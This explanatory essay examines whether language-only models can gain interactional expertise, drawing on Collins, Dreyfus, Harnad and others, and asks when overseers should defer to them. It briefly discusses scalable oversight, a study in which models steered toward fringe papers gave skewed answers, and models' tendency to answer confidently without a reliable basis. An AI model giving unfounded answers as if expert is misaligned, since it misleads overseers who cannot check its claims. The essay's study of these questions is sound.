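# Can language-only models acquire interactional expertise, and when should overseers defer to them?

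## Talking like an expert and working as one

Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss a field fluently and make sound technical judgements about it without being able to do its work. Contributory expertise is the ability to do that work and add to it. The Cardiff University sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew the distinction. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) traces the first printed use of "interactional expertise" to a paper they published in 2002. They had in mind people such as managers of large scientific projects, specialist journalists and sociologists who study scientists. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of it, also discuss specialist subjects fluently, but most readers have little means of telling how competent the models are.

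The first case was Collins himself. From 1972 he studied the physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. For ten years from the mid-1990s he went to most of their conferences and emailed them continually. Collins (2016) reports in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that by the late 1990s he could talk fluently and technically with them about their physics. He had never built apparatus, done the field's calculations, worked on its theory or co-written any of its papers.

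An exchange from 2000 gives an idea of the level of discussion. Barry Barish then directed LIGO, an American project to detect gravitational waves using laser beams in arms four kilometres long. Collins, borrowing an argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, told Barish that it was too early to build the big machines with confidence because nobody yet understood the sources of noise well enough. Barish replied that a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to the necessary level, so the full-size machine only had to do as well over a greater length, which would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, an arrangement of mirrors that sends escaping light back in to strengthen the beam. It had not, and the big machine would need it. Collins then asked whether the new configuration could add noise of its own. "Of course," said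 Barish, though he counted that as "technical" noise, tedious to remove but no threat to the project.

When Collins wrote up the exchange, he stopped just before his own question and invited readers who had followed the physics so far to supply the next move. He told them that anyone who could not had less interactional expertise than he did, even if his clear explanations had made them feel they understood. A single episode annotated by one of its two participants cannot measure anything, but it does illustrate the difference between two easily confused abilities, following an explanation and carrying on the argument when the explanation stops. It also shows a limit, since Barish had to build the machine and answer for it and Collins did not. Collins and Evans quote Collins's own verdict that he was not really contradicting Barish, because "nothing turns on what I think".

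The question for language models is whether learning from text can take them as far as Collins got, or further, and in which fields. Most of the people who oversee these models could not have answered Barish either, yet they have to decide what to do with the output of a model that perhaps could.

### The ladder of expertise

In *Rethinking Expertise*, Collins and Evans (2007) set out a "periodic table of expertises", one row of which is ordered from lowest to highest. The lowest level is beer-mat knowledge, which consists of facts short enough to fit on a drinks coaster, such as that gravitational waves travel at the speed of light. A person can recite such a fact without being able to do anything with it. The next level is popular understanding, which people get from serious journalism and popular books. It is good enough for settled science but misleads at the research front because, as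 Collins and Thorne (2026) point out in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, popular accounts tend to present research in progress as if it were as certain as finished results.

The third level is primary source knowledge. Someone with only a general education and an idea of how libraries work can reach it by persevering with a field's professional journals. The next level is interactional expertise, and the highest is contributory expertise.

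The lower three rungs require only the language and general background that most members of a society share. The upper two also require know-how specific to the field, which Collins and Evans say people acquire by spending time with those who have it. Contributory experts therefore have interactional expertise as well. A novice in gravitational-wave physics learns one narrow practical job, such as designing mirror suspensions, and depends on conversation to understand everyone else's. Collins concludes that an outsider who learns only the talk is not much worse off than the novice, who learns the talk and just one of the many jobs.

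If that is right, much of science depends on interactional expertise. Project managers choose between technologies they have never worked on. Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, agreed that this expertise was central to his role (Collins 2018, *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*). Referees seldom have hands-on experience of the exact techniques they judge. Committees that settle technical questions spend their meetings talking, with the calculations already done elsewhere.

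*Spot the physicist*, a review of the book in Physics World, questions the suggestion that many physicists hardly need mathematics. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer also doubted the claim about refereeing, arguing that a physicist from another specialism would judge a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist with perfect command of the talk, because experience of doing physics carries over. This objection has force because referees and managers nearly always have contributory expertise in a related field, so their success is weak evidence for what talk can do by itself.

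The boundary between interactional and contributory expertise, the top two rungs of the ladder, is also blurred. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they cannot say where one ends and the other begins in a field such as literary criticism, which has no obvious practical component apart from the talk. Referees present the same problem, since they work mainly by interactional expertise yet plainly contribute. The three authors regard this as a philosophical irritation with no pressing consequences, but the consequences are larger for language models. Where a field's work consists of producing text, a system that handles the text well enough is already doing some of the work, so the two kinds of expertise start to merge.

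### The gap between reading and joining in

Collins and Evans put the widest gap on the ladder between the third rung and the fourth. A field's literature doesn't show which parts of it specialists take seriously. Collins notes that professionals ignore some published papers that look just like others in the same journal. In 1996 Joseph Weber, whose early claims to have detected gravitational waves the field had rejected, published a paper linking those detections to bursts of gamma rays. It had no visible effect on the gravitational-wave community. A diligent outsider reading the journals would have found it and, with nothing in the paper to warn them, might well have counted it as evidence.

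Collins and Evans use this case to set the minimum for interactional expertise. A person must have spent long enough among the specialists to know, without formal explanation, which publications they consider credible. Collins and his colleagues call this knowledge of whom and what to take seriously domain-specific discrimination. Their second test case is the controversy over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Parents who suspected that the vaccine had caused their children's autism had strong reason to study the subject, and many did so in depth. But they had no contact with the specialists' conversation, so they could not recognise a paper that the specialists had long since dismissed.

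In 2014, two critics, Plaisance and Kennedy, proposed returning to the looser 2002 definition, which required only enough expertise to "interact interestingly" with a field's experts. They wanted to admit more members of the public to technical debates. Collins and Evans refused, arguing that people with strong views on a science often wrongly believe they speak its language. Language models easily meet the looser standard, but whether they meet the stricter one is an empirical question.

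A text-trained model seems to fall between reading a field's literature and taking part in its conversation. It has taken in more of the literature than any human could, along with much of the informal writing around it, but it has no experience of laboratory work or of talking with scientists at conferences. Collins and Thorne place such models on the reading side. They argue that new science begins as speech in small closed groups, where scientists also form decisions about what to ignore, which they write down later or, often, never. They allow that a model might "stumble on" some of the same decisions, since work that a field ignores leaves a thin statistical trace in what the field writes. But they doubt that physicists would accept this as a substitute, because new ideas leave a thin trace too.

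Part of this argument is more about access than about text itself. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as conversation, provided that the people exchanging them already know each other from meeting face to face. On that view, a model lacks the insiders' talk because their messages and meetings are not in its training data, which a developer could in principle change. Collins and Thorne imagine a model placed in a community of physicists and picking up its speech as Collins did. They add that the model would still lack what Collins lacks, a broad apprenticeship in physics before specializing.

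### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Most of what members of a field share with each other but leave out of its journals is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) divided it into three kinds according to what keeps it from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't, either because they are keeping it secret or because it does not occur to them that a newcomer needs telling. For example, a host may forget to mention that the front door only unlocks if you pull it towards you while turning the key. One sentence would be enough to explain this, but the guest does not know to ask.

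Somatic tacit knowledge lies in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle, which riders do without being able to explain how. Riding in traffic takes collective tacit knowledge, which lies in the shared practice of a group. A cyclist has to judge what a driver's hesitation means, or how much of a gap it is acceptable to take, and the right answer in one city can be rude or dangerous in another. Language is also collective tacit knowledge. In a passage reproduced on the blog Knowledge Problem (2010), Collins writes that individuals can only "borrow" such knowledge, because the community of speakers keeps changing it in ways no single speaker controls.

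Collins first met the relational kind, before he had a name for it, around the start of the 1970s, among scientists trying to build a new type of gas laser, the TEA laser. The circuit diagram included a capacitor as heavy as a car battery, so builders who had only the diagram stood it on the bench. This required a long lead up to the top electrode, and the laser did not work because a long lead has too much inductance, a resistance to sudden changes of current. Builders who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short and gave their lasers a chance of working. A builder could get the mounting right without ever having thought about inductance, and the explanation became widely known only later. Collins and Thorne conclude that knowledge of this kind gets into print over time, while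 research keeps producing more of it.

Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge, but that nobody can spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". He allows that a future science of social life might prove him wrong. He also warns against assigning a whole craft to one kind, because nearly every skilled activity mixes all three and a learner cannot feel the difference between them.

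This suggests roughly where a model that learns from text should do well or badly. It can learn relational knowledge once somebody writes it down. Reading can't teach somatic knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle, but Collins maintains that a person who cannot ride could, after enough immersion in riders' conversation, say everything about riding that a rider could say. This is an instance of his strong interactional hypothesis, the conjecture that someone who has learned only practitioners' language can match a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Most of the disagreement about machines concerns collective knowledge, and whether written text carries enough of a group's practice for a system outside the group to learn it.

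### What counts as a language-only model

A language-only model is trained only to predict text, without images, tools or practice on tasks. Training gives the model a passage, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts it according to the size of the error. All the model's resulting abilities come from patterns in what people have written.

The leading models of 2026 do not fit that description. They start with text prediction on a vast scale, but they also learn from images, from using tools such as web search and code execution, and from practice, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. A model that has written thousands of programs and had the failures marked has done something closer to an apprentice's work than to reading.

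The subject therefore involves two questions. The theoretical one, which Collins and his critics have argued about, is how much of an expertise can be acquired through language alone. The practical one is what current systems can do, however they learned to do it. Evidence about one may not apply to the other. If a current model matches a panel of chemists, that is weak evidence that text was sufficient, since the model may have learned the decisive part by practice. Nor can we infer much about newer models from the failure of an older one trained only on text.

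### Overseers, deference and verification

An overseer is the person or institution that must accept, check or reject a model's claim. One example is a funding officer who receives a model's claim that a proposed detector will suffer from a noise source its designers missed. Regulators and hospital boards are also overseers. Many overseers are on the second or third rung of the ladder for the field in question, and on the first rung for most other fields.

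Deference means accepting a claim because of who or what made it, without judging its grounds oneself. People often defer to doctors and structural engineers, usually with good reason. Deferring to a model carries its own risks. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set custom models to prioritize fringe papers on gravitational waves and on the fine structure constant, a basic number in physics, and report that such material easily influences the answers.

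Even firm evidence that a model has interactional expertise would not settle whether overseers should defer to it. Collins defines an expert as someone socialised by a community of specialists, and he deliberately does not require the expert to be right. Astrology has experts in this sense, and two physicists can disagree fiercely without either being less of an expert. Overseers want true claims and sound advice, and a model's ability to talk like a member of the community is evidence of those only to the extent that the community's judgements are reliable.

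Verifying a claim means testing it without relying on trust in its source. The funding officer could ask for a noise measurement on a prototype, and the result would not depend on how persuasively the model wrote. Some claims are easy to check this way, but others would take years to test or require expertise that the overseer lacks.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker judges supervise systems that know more or can do more than the judges do. For example, a judge might have two models argue opposite sides of a question, or break a long piece of reasoning into steps small enough to check one at a time. The judge is then in roughly the same position as Collins's readers when he broke off the transcript, able to follow each move once someone has made it but unable to say which move is missing.

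## The view that language is enough, and the objection from the body

Collins claims that a person who cannot ride a bicycle could learn to say everything a rider says. He bases this claim on an argument about how groups differ from individuals. He first published the argument in the 1990s, before the term "interactional expertise" existed, in a dispute about whether computers need bodies to be intelligent.

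### What the group needs and what the individual needs

The argument begins with the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who used the phrase "form of life" for the shared activities that give a group's words their meaning. In 1958 the philosopher Peter Winch developed the idea, using germs as an example. Surgeons' scrubbing before an operation would look like an odd ritual to anyone without the concept of a germ, and the concept would mean nothing in a hospital where surgeons didn't scrub. A society therefore needs both the concept and the practice, but most people who know what a germ is have never scrubbed for surgery. They learned the concept by growing up talking with people who take hygiene for granted.

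According to Collins and Evans's separation principle, language and practice together create a group's way of life, but one person can acquire the understanding that goes with it from the language alone, by spending long enough among its speakers. "Understanding" here means what someone can show in conversation, not the ability to carry out the practice.

The principle depends on learners getting more from language than the facts speakers state. Collins treats speaking as a skill in itself, one that involves much tacit knowledge and that people learn by practising among fluent speakers. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) adds that learners pick up a good deal from the relation between what speakers say and what they leave unsaid.

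Collins's best-known illustration starts from Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher famous for arguing that computers cannot be intelligent without bodies, attributed this to the lion's anatomy, because an animal whose legs do not bend like ours has no use for chairs and would not share our concept of one. Collins answered that the bodies that matter are those of the lion's companions. A lion cub with the capacity for conversation, brought up in human society, would learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as we do, despite its legs. A talking lion from the savannah would baffle us because it had learned its language from other lions. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but denies that each speaker needs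 such a body.

The principle has limits. A community of talkers alone could not create or sustain a specialist language, and Collins and Evans suggest that even one person's command of it would decay or drift without regular contact with practitioners' talk. They add that nobody has properly tested this. If they are right, a model whose training stopped on a certain date should become outdated soonest in fast-moving fields.

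Learning about something through language also requires that people talk about it. Collins gives the example of front-line war. Soldiers are reluctant to describe it to people who were not there, and much of the public talk about war is jingoistic, so a young man could listen to a great deal of it and get a false idea of combat. Written language has similar gaps and distortions, and a system that learns only from writing will tend to share them.

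### Madeleine and the strong interactional hypothesis

Lions cannot talk, so the argument had to rest on a human case. The neurologist Oliver Sacks described one in 1985, in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. His patient Madeleine had been blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, used a wheelchair and could not use her hands, even to read Braille. Sacks found her eloquent, highly intelligent and very well read.

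Douglas Lenat brought Madeleine into the dispute with Dreyfus. He led Cyc, a ten-year AI project to write down the millions of everyday facts and rules that people take for granted and give them to a computer. He reasoned that if Madeleine had acquired common sense with so little use of her body, a computer could do it too. Collins agreed that common sense requires little use of the body, but he still expected computers to fail because he thought nobody could make them members of a society.

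The two sides describe how Madeleine learned differently. Dreyfus (1992) says she acquired common sense from books that people read to her, while Collins attributes her fluency to long conversations with her carers. In a passage from Sacks reproduced on the website book excerptise, she tells him that "talking-books or other people" did all her reading for her, so she took in a lot of written language by ear. Anyone who wants to draw a lesson about text-trained models needs to know how much of her understanding came from the books and how much from a lifetime of people answering her, but the passage does not show this.

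Collins and Evans generalised from such cases to the strong interactional hypothesis, that talk alone can in principle make someone as fluent as a practitioner. They present it as a bold conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a risky claim that scientists should try to refute. They admit that Sacks is not a reliable source for it, because he was writing for another purpose. They say that when they began testing blind people, they did not really believe the hypothesis and were looking for where it failed. They were surprised that it did not fail there. They now think it needs modifying for some congenital conditions that affect early brain development.

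The hypothesis is hard to prove or refute. Defenders can say that someone who fails a test never had a full opportunity to learn the talk, and critics can attribute a pass partly to understanding picked up by watching or doing. Collins and Evans use the first defence in replying to Rodrigo Ribeiro, who seems to have shown that people more deeply immersed in a practice understand it better. They reply that such people also hear more of the talk. This reply is fair, but it could explain away almost any advantage practitioners turned out to have.

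Testing a language-only model would remove one of these difficulties. Its developer knows that it has never watched or done anything, so practice could not explain its success if it passed on questions whose answers were not in its training text. A failure would still be ambiguous, because the written record contains only part of what a field's members say to each other.

### What a body might supply

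Dreyfus thought that Lenat had misdescribed Madeleine. She was an expert at dealing with people. She had physical and emotional feelings, and a body with an inside and an outside that could move about in the world. All of this helped her imagine what other people were doing when they told her about it. So her case leaves open the possibility that acquiring common sense, even from books, requires bodily skill and imagination. The philosopher Evan Selinger agreed, and he and Dreyfus stressed that she had a sense of front and back. On this view, she had lost many abilities but kept the basic orientation needed to understand talk of near and far, or in and out.

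One of Lenat's own examples illustrates Dreyfus's objection. In "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", "it" refers to the dog. If the second sentence is "She pressed her nose up against it", "it" refers to the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining themselves at the shop front, wanting to get closer to something behind the glass, and that a list of facts about dogs and windows would not be enough. In 2020 Collins still described a similar puzzle, about whether a trophy or a suitcase was too big, as beyond computers. By the early 2020s, models trained on text alone had largely mastered such puzzles. A system without a body can therefore solve them, even if people may well do so by imagining themselves in the scene.

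Dreyfus argued against programs built from hand-written facts and rules, and it is unclear how far his argument applies beyond them. Selinger later maintained that it supported conclusions only about that kind of AI. Collins (2008) replied in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* that he had always taken Dreyfus to be making a general claim, and that if Selinger was right, his own disagreement with Dreyfus was smaller than he had thought.

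Selinger raised a broader challenge of his own in a four-part exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), where he asked how an entity with no body could become fluent in any language. Collins was already a fluent adult when he started listening to physicists, and the colour-blind people he had tested on talk about colour were fluent adults too. Neither case shows that an entity could acquire language without a body. Guo (2026), in *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition*, adds that basic concepts such as up and down, or containment, seem to come from the way human bodies are built and move, and asks whether an entity that had never felt itself balance could understand justice as a kind of balance.

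Guo also recounts a hypothetical test from the 2007 exchange that would settle the matter but would be unethical to run. An experimenter would put an infant from birth into a sensory deprivation machine that limited its perception to what the theory allows. Only Collins could talk to it. If the child grew into a competent speaker, he would have proved his point. In Selinger and colleagues' summary, Collins conceded that he had shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he had thought. But he maintained that the body Selinger required was a "vestigial thing", and that researchers would learn more by asking how the ability to become socialised declines as the body is pared away. Dreyfus granted that both had a point but still thought Collins was missing the importance of bodily engagement for full understanding.

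Training a language-only model is the nearest anyone has come to that experiment. It is a poor match, because the imagined infant has a human brain and somebody to talk to, while the model has neither and learns from far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The result still bears on Selinger's question, because something with no body became fluent, at least in the sense of handling ordinary language well in conversation. A defender of Dreyfus could say that the model borrows its fluency from millions of writers who had bodies. That is true, but the lion cub also borrows its fluency from people with bodies.

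Dreyfus's most practical objection concerned surgery. He wrote that a person who has mastered surgeons' talk still does not understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. Collins replied that one could learn to speak fluently about all those cuts, including their value and purpose, without being able to tell them apart by looking. They are partly using "understand" in two senses, but the difference would matter to a hospital taking advice from a model. A fluent talker might reason well about an operation once somebody had described the patient correctly. If the description left out something a surgeon would have seen at a glance, the talker could hardly supply it.

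### Collins's retreat from Lenat

By 2008 Collins had concluded that a machine must be embedded in social life but needs only a "minimal body" to become so, though the exact minimum was still to be worked out. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, had already objected that he misunderstood embodiment. They charged, among other things, that he treated the body as the sum of its parts, as if one could remove senses and limbs one at a time and see what was left.

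In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins revisited the whole dispute. Imogen is an imaginary person who comes to understand a group she was not born into by immersing herself in its talk. His main conclusion was that any sufficiently able human could do this with any human culture. He did not extend this conclusion to computers, and to explain why, he distinguished three things that people mean by "the body".

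The individual body is a particular person's body, with its own abilities. Collins still thinks it makes no difference to what a person can understand. If it did, he argues, nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. He says Dreyfus was forced to accept that conclusion.

The species body is the typical human form, which shaped the human brain and speech organs together over evolutionary time. Collins changed his mind about its importance, calling his earlier, unqualified support for Lenat "over-hasty". He imagines someone arguing that if Madeleine's case proves bodies unimportant, a dog or chimpanzee raised among people ought to become as fluent as they are. Pets get excellent conditions for socialisation, but none has learned to hold a conversation. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, and she had one because her ancestors had human bodies.

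Dreyfus and Selinger had pointed to the generalised body, a body with senses, an up and a down, and a front and a back. Madeleine had one, unlike a computer without robotic parts. Collins allows that computers may need one, but he leaves the burden of proof with its defenders. He complains that they have never said how much of it could be lost before understanding became impossible.

The comparison with animals shows that immersion is not enough without a suitable learner, but it doesn't show that such a learner has to come from human evolution. Collins wrote that a machine that mimicked the human brain could in principle be socialised through spoken language alone, and that deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, had shown promise but was "not there yet". Six years later, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that models converse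 fluently on virtually any topic and reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Collins has always had a longer and more searching test in mind, but no dog would pass even a short one, so the analogy between computers and animals has lost much of its force. His remaining case against language models is mostly about membership of a society.

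### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

Another objection is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would look up one string of characters and find only more strings. They could keep looking strings up forever without learning what any of them stood for. Something other than symbols has to connect at least some of the symbols to the world.

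Harnad thought that at least some words must be linked directly to experience, but not every word. A child who has learned to pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". This explains how Collins could learn about mirror suspensions by listening to physicists, and how Madeleine could learn about things she had never touched or seen. Both already had grounded words that descriptions could build on. A language-only model has no grounded words, so on Harnad's account the success of human learners gives no reason to expect the model to succeed.

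Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made a similar case in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers are stranded on separate desert islands and send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but by noticing patterns in the messages, it eventually learns to predict how one speaker will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that speaker's place.

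The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can reply with the kind of encouragement that has followed similar messages before. But it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it could not build the catapult or suggest how to fix it. Finally, the islander says a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, because its training data does not contain the connection between words and the world.

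Bender and Koller's story contains a prediction and a claim about meaning. The prediction is that such a system will fail when it gets an unfamiliar practical request. This has fared badly, since current models give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have an advantage over the octopus, which had heard only two people chatting, because their training text contains thousands of descriptions of bears, weapons and emergencies. Their success doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller can say that the islander does the interpreting and the octopus only supplies marks that happen to be interpretable. Someone who needs advice will mostly care about the prediction. The claim about meaning would affect them only if meaningless advice were wrong more often, or in ways that are harder to spot.

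### What text carries from the world

Replies to the octopus argument all start from the fact that people who interacted with the world wrote the text, but differ on what a learner can get from it.

The most modest reply concerns reference, the link between a name and the thing it names. Saul Kripke argued that a speaker can refer to a person while knowing almost nothing about them, provided the name was passed down through a chain of speakers from someone who was in contact with that person. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this to models, as Millière and Buckner explain. If a model counts as part of the linguistic community, its uses of "LIGO" refer to LIGO because the physicists' did. Critics object that, on Kripke's account, a speaker must intend to use the name as others do, and it is unclear whether a model has intentions. Even if the reply succeeds, it does little to show that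 models can have expertise. Kripke's point was that people can refer to things they are ignorant of or badly mistaken about, so a model could refer to LIGO and be wrong about everything in it.

In a reply that bears more directly on expertise, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and so is "justice", which has no obvious object. People use these relations when they write, so text is rich evidence of them, and a model could learn them without encountering the things the concepts refer to. Collins's question to Barish about power recycling depended on relations of this kind, which a learner could get from text if somebody had written them down.

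Millière and Buckner list several difficulties. If meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, changing any one concept threatens to change the meaning of all the others. Statistical associations between words may only imitate the inferences that are supposed to give concepts their meaning. Ned Block, who developed this theory of meaning, also counted a concept's role in linking perception to action as part of its meaning, and concepts in a text model don't have that role in any straightforward sense.

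Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) ask instead what a model's internal states are for. On the theory they use, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and a history of selection has given the state that job. This history makes error possible, since a state can fail to do what it was selected to do. Training a model to predict the next word seems to select only for states that keep track of words. But developers usually then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which favours states that help it get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can come to represent the world without a body or images, and that adding these would not by itself make it do so.

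This argument answers the claim that chatbots need bodies well, but it is weaker on whether text prediction is enough. As Millière and Buckner present it, the argument relies especially on training in which people judge the model's own answers. A model trained that way is no longer a strict language-only case, even though it has still processed only text.

The clearest evidence that records can carry the structure of what they record comes from Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from games, with no board or rules in the training data. They then found that a simple statistical classifier could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. This board information might have been a by-product with no influence on the moves, so they altered the activity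 to "flip" a disc, and the model's next moves changed to ones that were legal on the altered board. Training on moves alone had produced something like a board inside the model, and the model was using it to choose moves.

However, later studies suggest that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, and there is no evidence that it plays out future moves before choosing one. Othello is also an unusually favourable case because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas a laboratory notebook doesn't capture the full state of a laboratory. For example, the TEA laser builders whom Collins studied could have published every measurement they thought worth recording and still left out how they mounted the capacitor.

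### From Madeleine to a model

Collins lacked the practices of gravitational-wave physics but had everything that an educated adult normally has. Madeleine lacked far more, but she could hear, and Sacks found that the basic sense of touch in her hands was intact. She also lived among people who talked to her, so she could ask questions when she was puzzled, and a carer could notice and correct her misunderstandings. A model in training on a fixed body of text may read millions of conversations, but it can't take part in them or ask about what it reads.

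The human cases therefore support a narrower conclusion than Lenat drew. They make it plausible that a person can talk well about a practice without having taken part in it. They do not settle whether reading alone would have been enough for Madeleine, let alone for a learner with no senses, because no human learner has ever had so much text and so little else. Collins has always specified immersion in spoken discourse, so a model that failed after reading everything would not refute his hypothesis, and a model that succeeded would show more than it claims.

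The rival theories imply that models should go wrong in different places. If Piantadosi and Hill are right, a model should be strong wherever a field's reasoning is densely written down, however remote the subject is from everyday experience, so it should do better at theoretical physics than at cheese-making. If Harnad's objection holds in full, it should have trouble with theoretical physics too, because words for abstract things ultimately get their meaning from words for things people can see and handle. Measuring what models know about colour and touch is one way to test which theory is right. The surgeon's case is a harder test because the judgement depends on something that nobody in the room has yet put into words.

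## The view that expertise requires membership of a group

Collins thinks language models lack an upbringing. In his view, knowledge belongs to groups, and individuals acquire it by becoming members. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) writes that most of what a brain does is "extract knowledge from the groups in which it is embedded". He compares a person to a thermometer, whose reading depends on the liquid it is in. Someone raised among French speakers speaks French, and someone who trains among surgeons picks up their sense of which cut is right, including what no surgeon has put into words.

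### Groups within groups

Collins calls his picture of society the fractal model, after shapes whose parts resemble the whole, such as a cauliflower with florets made of smaller florets. The top level consists of what nearly everyone in a society shares, such as its language, its basic moral code and its sense of what counts as dirty. Below that are groups such as scientists, Christians and cricketers. The scientists include physicists, the physicists include gravitational-wave physicists, and these include the few people who design mirror suspensions. People join a group at any level by mixing with its members, and an imitation game can test for membership at any level. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, and Collins describes the individual as a molecule whose atoms are groups.

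Having something in common is not enough to make people a group in this sense. Brown-haired people, for example, are not a group, because anyone questioned out of sight could pass as brown-haired by lying. Passing as a physicist is much harder because physicists share tacit knowledge.

The model also separates groups that look alike from outside. When the critic Goddiksen treated classroom teaching as a source of interactional expertise, Collins and Evans replied that a teaching assistant's expertise is in science as classrooms teach it, which is far from the social world of frontier research. By that reasoning, a language model trained on textbooks and lecture notes could be an expert in physics as it is taught but still an outsider to physics research.

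The idea that knowledge is collective can also count in favour of language models. *In Dialogue with Intelligence* (Vasilaki, 2025) describes them as instances of "Collective Human Knowledge", which people draw out through dialogue. If knowledge belongs to groups, a model trained on the writing of thousands of groups might hold more of it than any individual could. Collins would answer that groups write down only part of what they know, and that a model receives the writings of all groups together, including those of cranks.

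Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, takes a position between these two, proposing that models do capture "cultural intelligence" from text but may go wrong where people rely on being embedded in human life. A model might know that Charles is a king and how to help customers use a company's website, yet not know how to help King Charles use a health service website without a social blunder. Wallis offers this as a possibility, not a test result, though it would be easy to test.

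### Starting halfway through school

Collins divides a person's socialisation into three stages. Babies and toddlers get their spoken language and moral concepts from their families. Schools add written language and some early technical concepts. Universities and apprenticeships then teach the language and skills of a specialism. A language model begins with written text, so Collins reckons it skips the family stage and starts most of the way through the school stage.

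He thinks this deprives a model of the idea of truth. He speculates that babies acquire the idea when their carers call an object by the same name every time. A child whose carers called the rattle "dog" one day and "mother" the next would never learn to name things. Research groups also have to agree on what they are looking at, and like families, they do this by excluding most of the world's opinions. A model instead takes in all the opinions and calculates probabilities.

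To show that the problem is not simply a lack of consciousness, Collins imagines a newborn who can miraculously read and has the whole internet in place of a family. He thinks this child would not form a stable picture of the world either, even with an ordinary human mind.

Collins says himself that the part about babies is a guess, and he cites no studies of how children learn to support it. His argument also requires the internet to be less consistent than it is. People online disagree about vaccines and elections, but hardly ever about which animals are dogs. Collins accepts that models learn fluent English because nearly everyone they learn from writes it fluently. For the same reason, they should be able to learn anything else that nearly all writers agree on, including many facts.

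In 2026 Collins, Evans, Thorne and Paul Newbury extended the argument in a companion paper, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge*. They list 13 kinds of failure. Three involve a model's inability to reflect on what it knows, four arise in its dealings with people, and six are technical mistakes. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), a university news release, they argue that children develop a "classroom sensibility", a feel for when information is reliable, when evidence is sufficient and when to admit they are unsure, whereas models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis.

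The tendency to guess is real, but it may have causes other than the lack of a childhood. Even a well-brought-up student will learn to guess if an exam rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones. If developers score models that way, they could reduce the guessing by changing the scoring. The paper gives an example of each kind of failure, which shows that these failures happen, but not how often or whether they persist in newer models.

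### Correction after the fact

Developers found that a model trained only on internet text is not fit for release, so they train it further on demonstration answers and people's ratings. Collins calls this further training retrospective socialisation, in which programmers stand in for parents, but only after the model has read the internet. He cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which an early version gave an overview of how to build a bomb and a later version refused, and a *Time* story about workers in Kenya who labelled toxic text for OpenAI. He infers that the moral judgements involved are high up in the fractal, since Kenyans and Americans seem to share them.

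Collins concedes in a footnote that parents correct children too, but he answers that children already have truth and consistency to build on when the corrections start. Users also correct models, and Collins and Thorne allow that a system might store what it learns from conversations with individuals. If developers train later models on such conversations, the process begins to look like socialisation.

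What a model learns from correction depends largely on who corrects it. When a novice physicist says something foolish, other physicists correct them. Most people who ask a chatbot about physics are not physicists, so training on their approval rewards answers that sound right to outsiders. Developers can pay specialists to grade the answers, which is closer to an apprenticeship, but a physicist who does this is still not including the model in conversations among physicists.

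Collins has a larger, political worry about who decides which values and opinions the corrections will instil. He objects to leaving that decision to the wealthy people who own AI companies.

### From talk to settled text

Collins and Thorne (2026) use this general view to predict where models will be reliable. They picture scientific knowledge as moving along a line. A new idea starts as talk among a few people who know each other, and most ideas get no further. If one survives, its supporters and critics argue about it in emails, drafts, preprints and journals, and the disagreement narrows. Eventually the field treats it as settled, and people outside can use it without knowing that anyone disputed it.

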